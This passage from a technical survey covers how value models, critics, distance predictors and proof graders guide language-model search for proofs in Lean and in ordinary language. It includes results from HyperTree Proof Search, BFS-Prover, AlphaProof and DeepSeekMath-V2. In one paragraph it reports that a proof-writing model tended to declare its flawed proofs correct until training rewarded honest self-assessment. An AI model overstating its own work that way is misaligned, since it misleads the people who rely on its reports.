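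(correctness of the step × chance of success afterwards)^α

where α sets the strength of guidance. A step with a correctness of 0.9 and a chance of success of 0.6 passes 54 per cent of the time at α = 1, but less than 5 per cent of the time at α = 5. After five rejections, the method draws one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. A majority vote among the finished solutions decides the answer. One overrated opening therefore can't take over the whole population, as it can when solutions compete for places.

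Fadeeva and colleagues compared the method with beam search, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and voting on five benchmarks, including MATH and OlympiadBench, and report higher average accuracy with fewer generated tokens. Their main theorem covers a single step and assumes exact scores. Under that assumption, every accepted step follows the target distribution, and only the draws made after five rejections distort it. They describe these draws as relatively infrequent, but at α = 1 they occurred at about 46 per cent of steps. They also extend the theorem to whole solutions and analyze how stable the method is when the scores are imperfect.

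None of these mathematics experiments directly measures amplification. One way to measure it would be to add a known error to a scorer and compare the error's effect on short and long derivations of similar difficulty, using the same base model.

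## What a partial proof offers to check

Methods that correct a scorer's errors, such as backtracking, work best when the reward for the finished text is exact. For a numerical exercise, comparing the result with a known answer provides that reward. This does not work for a proof, because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational ends with that claim, whether or not the argument is valid. A majority vote among attempts fails for the same reason. The final reward has to come from a proof assistant or a grader that checks the whole argument.

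### Two lines into a proof

The usual proof that √2 is irrational takes four lines.

1. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even.
3. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too.
4. Now a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1. So √2 is irrational.

Line 1 is a deliberately false assumption, and the facts about even numbers in lines 2 and 3 become useful only in line 4. The table shows what three kinds of scorer should measure after line 2.

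| Scorer | What the score should measure | Score after line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | How people would rate this text against another answer | Unclear, because its training covered only finished answers |
| Step-correctness judge | Whether line 2 follows from line 1 | High |
| Value model | The chance that the base model completes a valid proof from here | High if the base model knows the proof, perhaps low otherwise |

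In a proof that √2 is irrational, the judge has to check whether a² = 2b² follows from the earlier steps. No positive whole numbers satisfy the equation, so a judge that tested it by itself would reject a sound proof.

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether the proof will succeed. Suppose someone uses the same argument to try to prove that √4 is irrational, which is false. Line 2 becomes a² = 4b², so a is even, and the inference is still valid. The argument fails only in line 3, where a = 2c gives b² = c², which doesn't make b even. The judge should give both versions of line 2 full marks. But the value is close to 1 in the √2 proof for a base model that knows it, and 0 in the √4 proof for any model.

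As the Game of 24 showed, a step in deriving a number can be valid without making progress, and the same is true of a step in a proof. The main difference is the final check, which is harder for a proof and must reject a false line even if the conclusion is right.

### Tactics and goals

A proof assistant checks the validity of a proof one step at a time. In Lean, which most recent provers use, the steps are tactics. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) describes a tactic as a command for one deductive step, such as applying a theorem, rewriting an expression or splitting the goal into cases. Lean either returns an error or carries out the tactic and lists the goals that remain. These goals and the facts available for proving them form the proof state.

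*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example using the theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k.

| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| None yet | n + k ≤ m + k |
| Use induction on k | n + 0 ≤ m + 0, and n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 given n + k ≤ m + k |
| Apply the assumption n ≤ m | The second goal |
| Cancel the 1 on both sides, using a library theorem | n + k ≤ m + k given n + k ≤ m + k |
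| Apply the induction assumption | None |

The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean also handles the false first line of the √2 proof. A tactic adds the supposition to the assumptions and changes the goal to deriving a contradiction, so the state records that the line is assumed in order to be refuted.

Lean can accept a tactic that doesn't help the proof. To prove 3 ≤ 5, a prover could use the rule that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z, with y = 10. Lean accepts this tactic because the rule is valid, and returns the goals 3 ≤ 10 and 10 ≤ 5. The second is false, so any further work on this branch is wasted. Lample and colleagues report that tactics often create goals that can't be proved, and they count this among the main differences from chess, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game.

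In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) present an open prover for Lean and report some measurements of valid but useless tactics. In one representative run, 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path from the theorem. In another check, their program could remove redundant tactics from 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one tactic.

Checking a single tactic is also slightly less reliable than checking a finished proof. Kripner and Straka found that Lean's interactive interface had accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every final proof as standalone code.

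### Estimating whether a goal can be proved

Since Lean doesn't measure progress, a prover needs its own estimate to decide which goals to work on. HyperTree Proof Search, an early system from Meta, trained a 600-million-parameter language model to propose tactics and also to act as a critic, estimating the probability that the search can prove a goal. This probability is close to a value, but it assumes that a whole search continues the proof, rather than the base model in a single pass.

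If a tactic leaves several goals, the prover must prove all of them. For simplicity, Lample and colleagues assume that the goals are independent and multiply their probabilities of being proved, so two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 have a combined chance of 0.45.

The critic learns from earlier searches. Its target is 1 for a goal that the search proved and 0 for a goal where every tactic failed. For goals that the search visited often but didn't settle, the target is the search's final estimate. Lample and colleagues tested this design on Metamath, an older proof system, and on a collection of 160 mathematical identities. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved.

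| Critic | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full critic | 68.6 | 57.4 | 78.1 |
| Target of 0 for every unproved goal | 67.6 | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| No critic | 64.8 | 52.2 | 65.6 |

This is good evidence that a learned estimate of progress helps, since the rest of the search stayed the same. It may understate the benefit, because the method without a critic gave every open goal a 0.5 chance of being proved, and multiplying these chances still favours tactics that leave fewer goals. The second row shows the danger of treating an unproved goal as unprovable, since a critic trained that way did slightly worse on the identities than no critic.

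### Estimating how much is left

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof instead estimates the distance to the end of the proof. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), reaching silver-medal level (Google DeepMind, 2024). Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof, which follows AlphaProof's search closely. The reward for a proof is −d, where d is the depth of its tree of tactics, and the critic predicts this reward for the part of the tree below the current goal.

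Depth and probability can rank the same tactics differently. If a tactic leaves ten goals, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the product of those chances is only 35 per cent. But if each goal needs one more tactic, the ten together add only one level of depth, because the prover can work on them separately.

A partial proof can be only a few steps from completion and still be hard to finish. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) includes a single-tactic Lean proof of an inequality from the 1964 IMO. The tactic is a general procedure for inequalities, and it succeeds because the prover supplied three hints: the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a are never negative. The theorem was therefore one step from a finished proof, but the prover still had to find those hints.

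In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can predict the number of steps left in a proof. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on states from about 80,000 successful proofs, labelling each state with that number. Given the current state and the tactics so far, the model was 75.8 per cent accurate, and its predictions were off by 3.15 steps on average. If accuracy means an exact match, the wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average.

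Without the earlier tactics, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent and the average error rose to 5.08 steps. Although the state contains everything needed to finish the proof, George and colleagues suggest that the earlier tactics reveal the overall strategy. So the distance, like a value, seems to depend on how this particular prover is likely to continue.

Combining the predicted distance with the tactic model's probabilities in a search improved the share of theorems proved by 3.8 per cent on a baseline of 41.4 per cent. The gain may have been modest partly because the training data came only from successful proofs. A dead end has no number of remaining steps, so the model never learned what to predict for an unprovable goal such as 10 ≤ 5. NanoProof's training has the same gap because it stores only successful proofs.

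To detect dead ends, *Aristotle* (2025), a prover from the company Harmonic, can try to prove the negation of any single goal as well as the goal itself. Proving that 10 ≤ 5 is false, for example, would rule out that branch. The value model learns from goals that the search proved and from nearby ones that it disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. The search then picks the most promising tactic and works first on the hardest goal that the tactic leaves, since the tactic is useless if that goal can't be proved.

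The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with complete Lean proofs, except for geometry, which a separate solver handled. It also used informal reasoning to propose lemmas and retrained itself on its failed attempts during the competition. The report on the system doesn't compare results with and without the value model, so that model's contribution is unknown.

### Ranking by the model's own probability

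BFS-Prover has no critic. It keeps a list of all unfinished proof states and always extends the one with the highest score, where a state reached after L tactics has

score = (sum of the log-probabilities of its tactics) / L^α

With α = 0, long proofs are at a disadvantage. If every tactic has a log-probability of −1, a state after four tactics scores −4 and one after nine scores −9. With α = 0.5 the scores are −2 and −3, and with α = 1 both are −1.

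On the test half of MiniF2F, a set of 488 formalized problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses, BFS-Prover solved 70.8 per cent with a fixed budget. Two earlier provers with critics, InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver, had solved 65.9 and 68.4 per cent. Their budgets allowed 4.9 million and 1.9 million tactics per theorem, plus calls to the critics, compared with about 2.5 million tactics for BFS-Prover. Xin and colleagues conclude that value functions may be unnecessary. But the comparison can't establish this, because the three systems also had different tactic models and training data, and nobody tested BFS-Prover with a critic or the other two without one.

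The result still contrasts with the experiments on informal reasoning by Agarwal and colleagues and by Dalal and colleagues, where searches guided by the model's own probability did badly. The difference may arise because Lean rejects every invalid tactic immediately, so the score is only needed to choose among valid ones, and because best-first search can return to any earlier state if the highest-scoring choice fails.

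The tactic model's training also matters. Xin and colleagues repeatedly trained it on tactics from the proofs it had found. Under ideal conditions, a model trained on its own successes learns the distribution given by the conditioning rule, so its probabilities would already contain an estimate of the value. BFS-Prover's training doesn't fully meet these conditions, partly because it leaves out the easiest proofs, but the model's probabilities should still reflect success more closely than an ordinary language model's.

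Lean's feedback added little further information. Xin and colleagues trained the model to prefer tactics from successful proofs to tactics that had caused errors in the same state. With the largest budget, this raised the success rate only from 70.4 to 70.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The search already discards invalid tactics, so it has little to gain from proposing fewer of them.

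*HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a system that used all three kinds of estimate. The system started with the model's average log-probability because there was too little search data to train a critic. It then added a predictor of the remaining distance to a finished proof, and a PRM. The PRM was trained to predict whether a state could still lead to a finished proof, so it was closer to a value model.

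### Writing the whole proof first

Other provers generate a complete Lean proof and check it at the end. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses this check as the verifiable reward in training, and *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) likewise gives feedback only after compiling the full proof. The language model doesn't receive the true proof state between tactics, so it has to infer which goals remain, but developers can use a large general model without building a search around it.

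The MiniF2F figures in the table are percentages of test problems solved, taken from the systems' own papers or from the surveys by Xin and colleagues and by Kripner and Straka. Model sizes and budgets differ greatly, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Prover | Basis for choosing what to extend | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | Learned chance of proving each goal | MiniF2F, 41.0 |
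| AlphaProof (2024) | Learned distance to the end | IMO 2024, silver level with a geometry program |
| HunyuanProver (2024) | Learned critics | MiniF2F, 68.4 |
| BFS-Prover (2025) | Model probability | MiniF2F, 73.0 over several settings |
| Aristotle (2025) | Learned value | IMO 2025, five of six problems |
| NanoProof (2026) | Learned distance to the end | MiniF2F, 50.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | None, samples whole proofs | MiniF2F, 88.1 |
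| Seed-Prover (2025) | None, writes whole proofs with much feedback from Lean | MiniF2F, 99.6 |

Whole-proof systems have the best MiniF2F scores, but they also use much larger models. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a search with a small model could compete at equal compute. Tactic-by-tactic search was also still improving. They report that the 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 reached 86.1 per cent, and 95.1 per cent when a general language model planned the proof.

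The two approaches have since become harder to distinguish. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to call tools while it works, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Two other agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

Some recent systems also use learned scores to choose among complete drafts. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a value function on pairs of failed proofs and their error messages to predict which proof is more worth revising. AlphaProof Nexus uses language-model raters to select promising proof sketches, whose gaps AlphaProof can try to fill. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Unlike a prefix,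 a draft with errors or gaps shows the whole plan of the argument.

### Grading a proof in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that former medallists graded the ordinary-language proofs an OpenAI model wrote for five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified. Experts can't grade the many thousands of proofs that training or a large search requires, so the reward has to come from a model trained to grade proofs.

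Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built one. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a language model write solutions, and had experts score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The grader writes an analysis of the proof and then a score s′. If s is the expert's score, its reward in training is

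1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it names doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems named in the grader's analysis exist and justify the score. Multiplying the reward by the second model's score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by that model, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

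They then trained a proof writer to grade its own work. An external grader's score for the proof counts for 76 per cent of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment counts for 24 per cent. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the writer accurately admits that it fails, but earns nothing if the writer claims success. Before this training, the writer tended to declare its proofs correct even when the external grader easily found errors.

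For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 complete proofs and 64 analyses of each. It repeatedly selects the best 64 proofs and rewrites each in response to eight of its analyses, until one proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds are complete. If a single analysis has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 0.1 per cent of the time, but repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the grader never detects.

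Human experts accepted the final proofs for five of the six 2025 IMO problems and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and for the others the system had usually identified the real faults. This is encouraging evidence for the grader, though it covers only 24 competition problems. Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker because the same grader produced the scores.

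None of these results concern unfinished proofs. Under the grader's rubric, the first two lines of the √2 proof should get 0 because most of the argument is missing. Using the grader to score prefixes would therefore repeat the mismatch in ARGS. A value model could instead predict the expected grade of the completed proof, but Shao and colleagues did not train one. Their grader also writes an analysis for each score, and the first round of the search alone requires 4,096 analyses, so calling it at every token would be impractical.

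### Right answers for wrong reasons

A grader matters even for problems with a numerical answer, because the answer can be right by accident. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Shao and colleagues state that models trained to produce correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept incorrect proofs as valid.

They do not measure how often a correct answer comes with invalid reasoning. The best estimate from experiments on guided decoding is still the 9 per cent that Khalifa and colleagues found for a small model on elementary word problems. The rate could be quite different for current models and harder problems.

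In a proof, the equivalent error is a gap in an argument for a true statement. Suppose line 3 of the √2 proof read only "likewise, b is even". The claim follows from line 2, but the proof no longer shows why. In the attempt at √4, the same sentence would complete a "proof" of a false claim. A grader has to decide whether the writer skipped an easy calculation or never had a reason, and can't tell which from the conclusion.

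### Guiding the tokens of a proof

A literature search found no tests of token-level reward guidance on formal or informal proofs. In Lean, such a test would have to work inside a tactic, which can be one to several dozen tokens long. Lean can't run half a tactic, so until the tactic is complete, there is no new verdict or proof state, and the only guide is a learned prediction.

Two provers intervene at single tokens, but with fixed rules instead of scores. Lample and colleagues set the probability of some theorem names to zero, so that a Metamath proof can't cite a result that depends on the theorem being proved. In NanoProof, Kripner and Straka limit how many of the tactics proposed for a goal can start with the same token, because duplicates had reduced the choice of tactics at 32 per cent of the goals in one run. With a small search budget, this raised NanoProof's success rate on MiniF2F's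 validation problems by 2.0 percentage points. A single token can therefore affect whether a prover succeeds, but this rule works by adding variety and doesn't predict which token is better.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks to reward each tactic, as well as rewarding the whole proof. This step-level feedback is used to train the model, not to steer a frozen one.

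The most relevant results come from Lample and colleagues' comparison of critics and the Q♯ experiments. Lample and colleagues show that a learned value helps a prover choose among goals and tactics. The Q♯ experiments show that a learned value applied at every token can improve mathematical solutions with numerical answers. A direct test could train one value model on Lean proofs, then use it once per tactic in one run and at every token in another. Lean would provide an exact final reward for both runs, so neither would need a grader.
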